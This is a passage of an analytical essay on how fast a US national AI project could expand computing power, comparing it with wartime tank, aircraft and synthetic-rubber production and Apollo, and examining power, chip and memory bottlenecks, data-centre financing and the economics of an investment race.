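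American factories also had orders long before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese attack of December 1941 that brought the country into the war. France and Britain began buying American combat aircraft in large numbers in 1938, which gave the manufacturers a reason to expand. An aircraft took about two years to go from design to large-scale production, so when Germany attacked in the spring of 1940, France had received only a third of the $300 million in planes and engines it had ordered. The American forces later used the capacity that these orders had paid for. In the summer of 1940 the government signed contracts with DuPont for an explosives plant and with Chrysler for a tank factory. The government paid for such plants and the companies ran them, so the companies did not risk owning factories that nobody needed after the war.

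Even with this start, American forces did not have all their equipment until late 1943 or early 1944. In the First World War, the United States began to mobilise its industry only after it declared war in April 1917. Its factories had finished 64 tanks by the armistice 19 months later, and 799 by the end of March 1919. Although the United States was the world's leading carmaker, its tank crews fought in French and British machines.

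After Pearl Harbor, new government plants were not enough, so hundreds of firms converted civilian factories to war production. A car plant already had machine tools, assembly lines, and engineers who knew how to make thousands of identical parts. Converting a factory still saves time. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant can retool completely in six to ten months, whereas a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more.

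Conversion was harder than it may seem. Chrysler's tank factory was a new building, to which the company contributed mainly its organisation and its people. Designs were often not ready either. By mid-1940, manufacturers had built only four of the 19 main aircraft models that Americans flew in the war. Each major change to a tank could stop production for months while workers changed the tools. Shipbuilders did better by settling on a standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship. It took 105 days to build in July 1942, just over 50 in 1943 and 40 by the end of the war.

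### Rubber, which had no factories to convert

In early 1942 Japan overran the plantations that supplied 97% of American natural rubber. The United States had no comparable source of its own and almost no synthetic rubber industry. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, explains why it was so hard to create one. The main synthetic, GR-S, combined one part styrene with three parts butadiene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so the government had no existing supplies to divert or plants to convert.

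The country had also wasted time. Standard Oil of New Jersey had a basic plan ready by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, thought the plants were extravagant and cancelled the programme in February 1941. He agreed to a smaller version in May, but nobody had started building a butadiene plant by the time of Pearl Harbor.

The government then paid about $700 million for 51 plants. Output of GR-S rose from about 3,300 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 in 1945, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). American Affairs gives a higher total for American rubber production, from 230 tons in 1941 to more than a million in 1945. Rubber started from a base near zero and has the highest multiplier of all Denain and Rivière's cases, but they also point out that the industry took four years to build, even with massive government funding.

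The wait came from the late decision and from an untested process for making butadiene out of oil. The time needed to build a single plant had little to do with it. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 men worked twelve-hour days, seven days a week, and the rubber units started up seven months after construction began, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

Butadiene from alcohol arrived much sooner than butadiene from oil, because the alcohol industry already existed. In January 1942 the War Production Board ordered whiskey distillers to switch 60% of their capacity to industrial alcohol. Alcohol-based butadiene plants were also simpler to build, and by June 1944 they had supplied about three quarters of all the butadiene produced. The three largest oil-based plants did not open until 1944, and they ran below their rated capacity.

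US planners had promised 400,000 tons of GR-S, a synthetic rubber, for 1943, but less than half of that was produced. In the meantime the government had to suppress demand for rubber. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee recommended nationwide petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Petrol was plentiful, but shorter and slower journeys saved tyres.

When synthetic rubber became plentiful in 1944, other shortages limited the production of rubber goods. Most products still needed some natural rubber. Experts had expected it to make up about 10% of the total, but its share was still about 30% at the end of the war, and aircraft tyres could use no synthetic rubber. Factories also ran short of milling machines, then workers, then carbon black, a powder that strengthens tyres. Field believes that the rubber shortage made an invasion of France in 1943 practically impossible,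 but a War Production Board official claimed in 1945 that it had delayed no military operation. Field's view of the invasion, unlike his account of the production failures, depends on an estimate of how much rubber an earlier invasion would have used.

He also argues that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have been much cheaper, at about $780 million against more than $2 billion to build and run the synthetic plants. AI chips are less suited to stockpiling. Berg and Ho assume that the computing power a dollar buys rises by 30% a year, so after three years in storage a chip would compete with new ones that offer more than twice as much computing power per dollar. A country that fears losing its supply would do better to install the chips early and use them.

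### When the state stopped buying

War production fell as abruptly as it had risen. By Harrison's figures, American output of tanks and self-propelled guns fell from 38,500 in 1943 to 20,500 in 1944, while the war was still going on, and artillery output fell by more than half in the same year. Aircraft production fell when the fighting ended, with American factories delivering roughly 96,000 military aircraft in 1944 and fewer than 2,000 in 1946. The rubber plant at Institute closed when the government ended its programme.

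Apollo's funding followed a similar but less steep curve. It grew tenfold in a few years to about $42 billion a year in inflation-adjusted dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because the agency had to pay for the rockets and spacecraft before it could fly them. By 1973, NASA was telling Congress that the programme had achieved its objectives and needed no money for the next year, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

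Production can also continue after its purpose has gone, if the state keeps paying. The American agency that built merchant ships for the First World War had delivered 470 by the armistice. It kept building until 1922 and finished 2,312 in total, about four fifths of them after the war.

What happens to the factories depends largely on whether the product has other buyers. Synthetic rubber had civilian buyers, unlike tanks, and the wartime programme laid the foundation for a profitable postwar industry. Data centres are more like rubber because companies already pay to use them, although a project could build many more than those customers would pay for.

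### The failures that drop out of the record

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a shock forced production up quickly. This is a sensible way to find out what is physically possible, but it leaves out shocks to which industry failed to respond. They say they cannot tell whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Governments at war can redirect whole industries, which a peacetime boom could not do, but machines that replace human labour might attract more money than tanks did.

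A table of fast growth would leave out failed projects, and the wartime rubber emergency alone produced several. In March 1942 Congress set aside $45 million to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. The shrub takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much. Officials also expected 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 but received 32,800. The same government backed these schemes and the synthetic rubber factories, with the same urgency.

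Peacetime efforts have failed too. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large fuel projects that private companies thought too risky. Energy prices fell, the Reagan administration did not support the corporation, and it had administrative and environmental problems. It closed in 1986. Stine contrasts the clear goals of the bomb and moon programmes with energy research, which had several, sometimes conflicting, goals and had to produce something consumers would buy. Building the most advanced AI is a much less clear goal than building a bomb, and a national AI project might also have commercial aims.

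All this makes the wartime multipliers better evidence of what a determined government can achieve when things go well than of what usually happens.

### Which parts of AI could move quickly

A national AI project could get some of what it needs as quickly as the car industry converted, including the chips that already run commercial services and the buildings to house them. Berg and Ho point out that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally count as very impressive. Some chipmaking capacity could also be converted, much as car plants were, because TSMC makes advanced phone processors with much the same equipment as AI chips. A government that could persuade TSMC to make fewer phone chips would get more AI chips well before any new factory opened. These chips would still need high-bandwidth memory and packaging, just as tyres needed natural rubber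 and carbon black.

New chip factories are more like the butadiene plants. Chip factories need specialised machines, some made by only one company in the world, and years of practice before most of their chips work. Denain and Rivière expect production of the precision gears in robot joints to be easier to expand than chip production, because gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and do not need clean rooms. The difficulty of expanding power supply is somewhere between the two. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch estimate that power plants of more than three gigawatts take about five years to build, but they think the government could claim gas-fired plants already on order, and they expect chips to be a tighter limit than power.

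The big difference from 1940 is that the American economy now has much less slack. Unemployment was about 4.5% at the end of 2025, less than a third of the 1940 rate on the broader count, and few of the unemployed were electricians or chip engineers. The makers of advanced chips, memory and gas turbines have more orders than they can fill. The arms industry also has less room to expand. Cancian and colleagues calculated in 2020 that replacing the stock of a major American weapon would take an average of 13.8 years at normal production rates, and 8.4 years at the fastest rates existing plants could manage. Makers of both weapons and AI chips avoid paying for capacity they don't expect to use.

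Private investors have already done for AI what the French and British orders did for aircraft. They have paid for factories, trained suppliers and settled designs, so a government that started now would have more to build on than in 1917. But they have also used up much of the easy growth. Berg and Ho found that spending $244 billion a year on AI hardware, the NASA share of GDP, would roughly match the level Nvidia's sales to American companies were already on course to reach. A state that wanted much more than this would have to speed up an industry that was already growing fast. American tank production was also growing fast in 1940, and its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.7. Tank makers could draw on idle workers and car plants, so chipmakers would probably accelerate by less, unless the state took production lines away from phones and other products.

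## How much computing power a crash programme could add

For an AI project, the nearest equivalent to tank output is the number of operations used to train a single model. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that an American national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as many as xAI used for Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time, and 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Private companies have since spent far more than the budget in that estimate, so a state would now add much less by spending the same amount.

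### The estimate of July 2025

Berg and Ho made the calculation in two ways. One begins with three years of the Apollo-sized budget, $244 billion a year.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of spending | 3 × $244 billion | $732 billion |
| Share that buys hardware | 80% | $586 billion |
| Better value in later years | 1, 1.3 and 1.69 times the first year's | equal to $779 billion at first-year prices |
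| Chip performance | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Less precise (8-bit) arithmetic, which doubles speed | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² operations a second |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.4 × 10²² operations a second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. The result is proportional to each factor, so doubling the run to 200 days would double it.

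The other calculation starts from the chips that American companies would own anyway. In mid-2025 they had AI hardware worth about $99 billion, and the trend in Nvidia's sales implied about $230 billion more each year. By the end of 2027 they would have 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho estimate that a 100-day run on all of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. With the table's figures for utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, the same run would come to about 1.9 × 10²⁹, so the two methods give fairly similar results. The count covers only Nvidia's chips, so it leaves out Google's own, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

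Berg and Ho say such a project would bring forward a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by about two years. That is about 500 times the computing power used to train Grok 3, which came out in early 2025. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate private companies would take about four and a half years to reach this size, in the middle of 2029. The project would reach it at the end of 2027.

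Pooling the companies' chips accounts for about half of this two-year gain. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is about a year's growth. Two years' growth requires 16 times as much. The budget only matched what companies were already on course to spend, so the remaining factor of three or four has to come from using more of the pooled chips for one training run. Those chips would be unavailable to paying customers or for smaller experiments for 100 days.

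### What private spending has changed

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. The Dutch bank Rabobank says Oracle has allocated another $50 billion. Together, the five companies plan to spend more than three times Berg and Ho's yearly budget. The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

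Berg and Ho's budget calculation can also be applied to private spending. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts spending by the largest technology companies at just over $400 billion in 2025. If they spend $780 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and 68% of the three-year total buys hardware, as in Epoch AI's data on large AI data centres, a 100-day run on all these chips would use about 3.2 × 10²⁹ operations, without any state money. This estimate is generous because the spending totals include data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses, although it leaves out chips bought before 2025.

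If the government added $244 billion in 2027, the stock of chips would grow by about 13%. Training runs are growing fourfold a year, so the increase equals about a month of that growth. The government would need about a trillion dollars, or a little over 3% of GDP, to double the four companies' likely spending in 2027.

Even then, much of the money might go toward higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of an earlier $190 billion spending forecast for 2026 to more expensive components. In October it cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Rabobank reports that all five companies told investors they would spend more if construction times and equipment supplies allowed it.

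Pooling would still help a good deal. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and the United States hosts about three quarters. If all of Google's chips are in the United States, a pool of every chip in the country would be three times Google's stock. If Google keeps the same share of its chips abroad as other owners do, the pool would be four times its American stock. Pooling would therefore be worth nine months to a year. A developer that owns or rents less than Google would gain more. In the scenario AI 2027, the plan to raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50% would be worth about eight months.

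The government could also add computing power by getting chips into use sooner. Companies cannot get enough electricity to run all the chips they already have, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. If chips wait three months for power in 2027, equipment bought with about $250 billion of that year's spending will be idle at any time. Ending the wait would add about as much working compute as spending the whole Apollo-sized budget, probably for much less money.

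### Whether 7.4 gigawatts would be enough

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. Their estimate is probably less than half of what the chips would actually need.

A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, so 27 million H100s would need about 34 GW. Berg and Ho add 10% for cooling and other overheads. They assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which roughly halves the total by 2027, to about 18.5 GW. They then multiply by the 40% utilisation figure to get 7.4 GW.

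The last step treats a chip that does 40% of its possible arithmetic as if it used 40% of its maximum power. But chips also use power to move data and while they wait for other chips. In a later cost model of a data centre, Epoch AI assumes that average power use is 71% of capacity and that overheads add 14%. On those figures, the 27 million chips would use between 13 and 14 GW on average and need a supply of about 19 GW.

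The cost of data centres supports the higher figure. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is hardware. At that price, the three-year budget of $732 billion would pay for almost 17 GW. If the same money bought only 7.4 GW, each gigawatt would cost about $99 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

The difference between 7.4 GW and 19 GW matters most if all the project's chips are to be in one place. Berg and Ho noted that companies already planned to open 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 19 GW. They also considered expanding the planned sites at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania with electricity from nearby power stations. Supplying 7.4 GW this way would take 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, which they thought residents would barely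 notice. Supplying 19 GW would take about 10% or 30%.

Generating equipment is cheap compared with chips. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 GW at about $8 billion, so 19 GW would cost about $20 billion, under 3% of the budget. A project could easily pay extra for power, but suppliers might not be able to deliver the equipment in time.

A project that left existing chips where they are would avoid most of the problem of finding power, because chips already in operation have it. But to train a single model, it would have to spread the work across many distant sites, which is harder than training in one place, and get chips from several makers to work together. If the project used the compute mainly to run many copies of a trained AI researcher, the distance between sites would matter much less.

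### How long new capacity takes

Companies are spending far more than they were in early 2025, but the IEA's central forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026) puts this down to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging.

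Published waiting times differ, partly because some measure one customer's wait and others a whole building project. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* summarises the International Energy Agency's figures for equipment.

| What the project needs | Current wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data centre with its own power supply | 18 months to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
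| US data centre on grid power | 30 months to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large gas turbines | 2–3 years or more | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Large transformers | over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

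Phillips-Robins and colleagues began with 20 large American data-centre projects, which took an average of 13 months to start operating with their own power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to each average because queues are growing and the sample probably favours fast projects. They also allowed another year for a 100-megawatt site to reach full capacity. These estimates exclude site selection and early permitting. A project that committed money to new sites in December 2026 could therefore open the first of them in mid-2028 and have them at full power in mid-2029. On grid power, each date would be a year later. New money can enlarge a training run before 2028 only if it goes into sites that companies are already building.

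**Gas turbines and grid connections.** Many developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI and Oracle placed the largest order yet for an onsite gas plant in October 2025, at 2.3 GW. But turbines are in short supply. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, is sold out through 2028, or beyond 2030 according to IFP, an American think tank. A data centre that runs on its own gas plant also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA estimates that this adds 30% to 70% to the capacity required, so a 19 GW project would need 25 to 32 GW of generators. The agency expects all the world's data centres to have only 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas power by 2030.

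High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, became scarce in late 2025 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Manufacturers plan to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones, because they fear being left with too much capacity.

New chip factories take longest. A factory announced now would start volume production in mid-2031 if it followed the schedule of TSMC's first Arizona factory. Until then, a project would depend mainly on existing factories, expansions already under way and production lines switched from other products.

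### What a government could speed up

Legal priority could save a project years of waiting for turbines, transformers and memory, while delaying other buyers. A national project that had already absorbed the main AI companies would gain less from priority, because many of the buyers it delayed would be its own members.

Faster permitting is a more realistic way to save time in some places, but permits in Texas can already be very quick. The operator of OpenAI's Abilene site applied for permission to run ten gas turbines on 11 January 2025 and received it 11 days later. In the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, opening a data centre takes about 22 months, compared with an American average of 24, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Emirati figure relies heavily on one unfinished project, but it gives little reason to expect state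 direction to make construction much faster than it already is in Texas.

Companies also have strong reasons to hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, which is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled. Companies often already pay extra where it brings a site into use sooner.

A government could probably do more with the electricity grid, where regulators and utilities make many of the decisions. It could let data centres connect early if they agree to cut their use when demand is high. Google has already agreed to such cuts for 1 GW of its demand. A government could also order utilities to serve the project before other customers, though in a region without spare power, this would leave less electricity for households and factories.

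A crash programme cannot do much to shorten the years it takes to build a new turbine or chip factory. A purchase guarantee might persuade a manufacturer to begin, but starting early is the main way to have the capacity in time.

### Research time and a war over Taiwan

Training a model hundreds of times larger than any before it takes a series of smaller experiments first, as well as chips and electricity. The experiments show which methods still work as models grow, and developers need the results of one before they can design the next. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time, and much more human effort, than expected. If developers wanted a 100-day trial at each tenfold increase, a thousandfold increase would take 300 days of training, even with unlimited chips. AI systems can now do more of the coding and analysis between runs, which should shorten the gaps,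 but they cannot shorten a 100-day run without more compute or a more efficient method.

A war over Taiwan would do more damage. It might persuade Washington to start a national project, but it could also stop the supply of most advanced chips. In the calculation with private spending, purchases in 2027 provide more than half of the compute. If a war cut off that year's deliveries, the largest possible training run would fall from about 3.2 × 10²⁹ operations to about 1.5 × 10²⁹. The government could still pool the chips already in the country, but for several years it could not buy many more at any price.

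## How private investors would behave

Private companies already plan to spend a larger share of GDP on AI than the United States spent on its railways. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that developers will complete 183 GW of American data centres by 2032. Building these and starting work on another 118 GW due later would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That is about nine times the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. An earlier draft of the paper put railway investment between 1865 and 1890 at 2.4% of GDP a year, and the telecoms boom around 2000 at 0.8%.

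The estimate of 183 GW adds up developers' planned projects, so it is better evidence of what investors want to build than of what they will finish. It is almost ten times the supply that the crash programme of July 2025 would have needed, and private builders face the same shortages of turbines, transformers and memory.

### Where the money comes from

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about eightfold since 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026. The companies need outside money to cover the difference, and they increasingly raise it without borrowing in their own names.

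Meta did this with Hyperion, a 2 GW data centre in Louisiana with about $30 billion of investment. It sold 80% of the project to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl and agreed to rent the site back. A company created only for this project owns the buildings and owes the debt. Lenders accept the arrangement because Meta has a strong credit rating and promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves early and the site has fallen in value.

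Much of the debt in such deals comes from private credit funds, which lend investors' money without going through a bank. Loans often cover 70 to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. If a loan covers 75%, the lenders start losing money once the data centre has lost more than a quarter of its value. These deals make Meta's own accounts look safer, but the economy as a whole has just as much debt, and it is harder to see who would bear the losses.

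### Why GDP rises by less than the spending

GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys a $100 server from Mexico, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so American GDP does not change.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, made this subtraction for 2025. Investment in computers, software and related equipment seemed to add more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter. Net of imports, it added almost 0.3 points in that quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, that was about a fifth of all growth. The economist Jason Furman had calculated that such equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. Both figures can be right, because foreign factories met much of that demand.

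A national AI project that bought most of its chips from Taiwan would raise the American investment share much more than American GDP. The larger effect on GDP would come later, when the data centres sold their services. Carpinelli and colleagues put the full cost of a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and the yearly rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million. A data centre that rents out all its racks at those prices pays for itself in about a year. But these are advertised prices, and they would fall if too much capacity opened at once.

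### What a race does to spending

Companies may build too much even if each calculates correctly. The simplest model of this is a Tullock contest, in which *n* companies compete for a prize worth *V*, such as lasting dominance of the AI market. No company can recover what it spends, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

If one company spends *x* and all companies together spend *X*, the company's expected profit is *Vx/X − x*. It will keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when *V(X − x)/X²* = 1. If all *n* companies are alike, *X* = *nx*, and each spends (*n* − 1)*V/n²*.

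| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

If five companies competed for a prize of $10 trillion, each would spend $1.6 trillion and expect a profit of $400 billion. If all five spent half as much, their chances of winning would be the same and each would save $800 billion. But each could then gain by outspending the others, so they would need a binding agreement to limit their spending.

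If a government merged the AI companies into one, the formula would give spending of zero, because a company without rivals has no race to win. The merged company would still invest to serve its customers, and it might race a foreign rival. But the government might have to replace some of the private money that competition used to bring in.

In this simple contest the prize is fixed, so spending only decides who gets it. Real AI investment also produces something useful. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a model in July 2026 that includes this benefit. The model, in *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), assumes that a few winners will take most of the revenue. A company that builds more reduces its rivals' chances but has no reason to consider their losses. Companies also commit early to get a head start, before they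 know how much customers will pay.

Debt makes the consequences worse. So does circular financing, in which a supplier buys shares in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. If revenue is lower than expected, companies in trouble have to sell specialised hardware when the other likely buyers are in trouble too. The hardware's price then falls, and lenders lose more. A larger boom leaves more hardware and debt, so the bust is deeper.

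Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values from company accounts and disclosed deals, and found that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times that amount where demand responds less to price. The likely reason for the higher ratio is that new capacity then attracts few new customers and mainly takes revenue from rivals. Applying these ratios to Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% of GDP would give an efficient level of about 2.4% or 1.2%. Even the lower figure is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, so the efficient AI industry in this model is still very large, though smaller than the one investors are planning.

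The warning about busts has some historical support. According to the BIS's annual report, as quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026), investment booms in canals, railways and the internet ended in reversals that caused recessions.

### Why private investment could also be too low

A company that invests in a new technology usually captures only part of the value it creates. Customers pay less than the product is worth to them, competitors copy it, and employees take what they have learned to other firms. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. If AI is similar, many projects that would benefit society will not be built, because they would lose money for their investors.

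This argument is stronger for research than for data centres. A new training method can spread to every competitor within months, but the owner of a chip can charge for each hour it is used. Companies might therefore do too little research that others can copy and build too many data centres. A government that wanted to correct both problems would pay for research and let private investors buy the chips, which is nearly the opposite of a project to build the largest possible cluster.

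*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) makes a different case for heavy investment. In its model, an economy can be stable at either a low or a high level of capital. A period of excessive optimism can move it from the low level to the high one, where wages are higher. The economy falls back if the optimism ends too early, but if it ends late enough, share prices drop while the capital stays in use.

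Railways fit this pattern well because the tracks lasted for generations after the first shareholders lost their money. AI data centres fit it less well because about two thirds of their cost is computing equipment, which may be out of date in four years. After a long slump, mainly the buildings, grid connections and power plants would be left.

### Saving when people expect to be rich

Rapid growth requires a lot of investment, which has to be funded by saving. But people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Not everyone can borrow at once, so rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. The risk that AI causes human extinction has the same effect, because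 people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

The standard formula for the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, no extinction risk and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%. Interest rates can rise long before growth does. If lenders saw a one-in-five chance of 30% growth next year, the rate on a one-year loan would already be nearly 8%.

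Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters that cover 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. But nobody in those data expected growth near 30%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), however, found that long-term interest rates usually fell after the release of important AI models and stayed lower for weeks. In the simplest model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The study came out before most of the advances of 2026, so investors may have changed their minds since.

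People also have a reason to save more. Workers who expect machines to replace them will need income from capital, and may buy as much capital as they can while they still earn wages. This could sustain investment in AI even if investors expect very fast growth.

Heavy borrowing by AI companies can also raise interest rates on its own. In early autumn 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that heavy bond sales by technology companies were crowding out other borrowing and helping to push up government bond yields. Dong (2026) reported the remark in *Banks Retreat, Bonds Sell at a Discount*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. High rates are therefore a poor test of whether investors expect an intelligence explosion, though they make data centres more expensive to build whatever the cause.

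### What the spending reveals about expectations

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out what companies must believe for their spending to make sense. The same five technology companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that spending only replaced old equipment, and a quarter of their equipment goes out of date each year, they owned $620 billion worth. The paper estimates that the five companies will spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

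In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If AI productivity is multiplied by *m*, companies multiply their capital by *m* in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Total spending is 620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75*m*), and setting this equal to 2,452 gives an *m* of about 2.7. The investment therefore loses money unless AI capital has become about 2.7 times as productive.

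This one jump in productivity would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. If both happen, the gain is 58 points. They chose 50% to represent the greatest uncertainty, not to estimate how likely a jump is. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reasonably treats the 5-point case as the most useful, and notes that even this case depends on strong assumptions about market power and the speed of investment.

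The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that companies invest the right amount on average. If the BIS model is correct and a third of the spending comes from racing, the remaining two thirds would justify an *m* of only about 1.9. If companies invest three times the efficient amount, *m* falls to about 1.2. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the problem and repeat the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive, with results from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This removes the contradiction of five companies each expecting to win the same customers, but it still assumes that each is right about its own prospects. In a summary of the paper, Wachter and Wachter describe the alternative to a productivity boom as the largest misallocation of capital in history.

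They forecast a much smaller rise in interest rates than Chow and colleagues do. They expect the rate on safe loans to rise by only about half a percentage point, because they treat further jumps as possible but far from certain. The extra return that shareholders demand for taking risks could rise by about three percentage points. Government borrowing would then become only slightly more expensive, but private companies would find it much harder to sell shares.

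### How a state draws money in

AI suppliers already guarantee some of their customers' debts, much as a government could. In 2026 investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of that debt. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. On $24 billion of loans, that difference comes to about $660 million a year in interest, which somewhat overstates the guarantee's value because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

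The American government could give larger guarantees than Broadcom, and its deal with MP Materials suggests that banks would respond by lending. Besides setting a minimum price for rare earths, the Pentagon guaranteed that a new magnet factory could sell everything it made for ten years. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs then committed to lend $1 billion for the factory.

Investors may also count on help that nobody has promised. For decades the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply because lenders assumed the government would rescue them, although no law required it. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and their bondholders lost nothing. If officials describe AI as a matter of national survival, lenders will have good reason to expect a similar rescue, and they will lend at interest rates too low for the risk to companies that already build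 too much.

### The rearmament contracts of 1940

The government can also get private companies to build by changing their taxes. By the summer of 1940 Congress had voted large sums for rearmament, but many manufacturers delayed signing contracts. They feared being left with idle factories after the war, and tax rules added to that fear by making companies deduct the cost of a factory over its useful life. If a $10 million factory had a life of 20 years, the owner could deduct only $500,000 a year from taxable profits. If orders stopped after three years, the owner would have paid tax on income that had only gone toward recovering the cost of the factory. Congress had also just tightened its limit on profits from contracts for ships and aircraft, and was preparing a tax on excess profits.

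Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that in a capitalist country "you have got to let business make money out of the process". In October Congress let companies deduct the cost of approved defence plants over five years, which raised the deduction in the example to $2 million a year. They could deduct the remainder sooner if the emergency ended early. The same law suspended the profit limit and introduced the excess profits tax, which made the faster deductions more valuable because each dollar deducted saved more tax. Even so, the government paid for most of the new war plants itself.

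The US government can offer AI companies little more through faster tax deductions. Since July 2025, US tax law has allowed them to deduct the full cost of servers in the first year. The government could extend this to data-centre buildings, which companies still deduct over many years, but buildings are the smaller part of the cost.

### How a state drives money out

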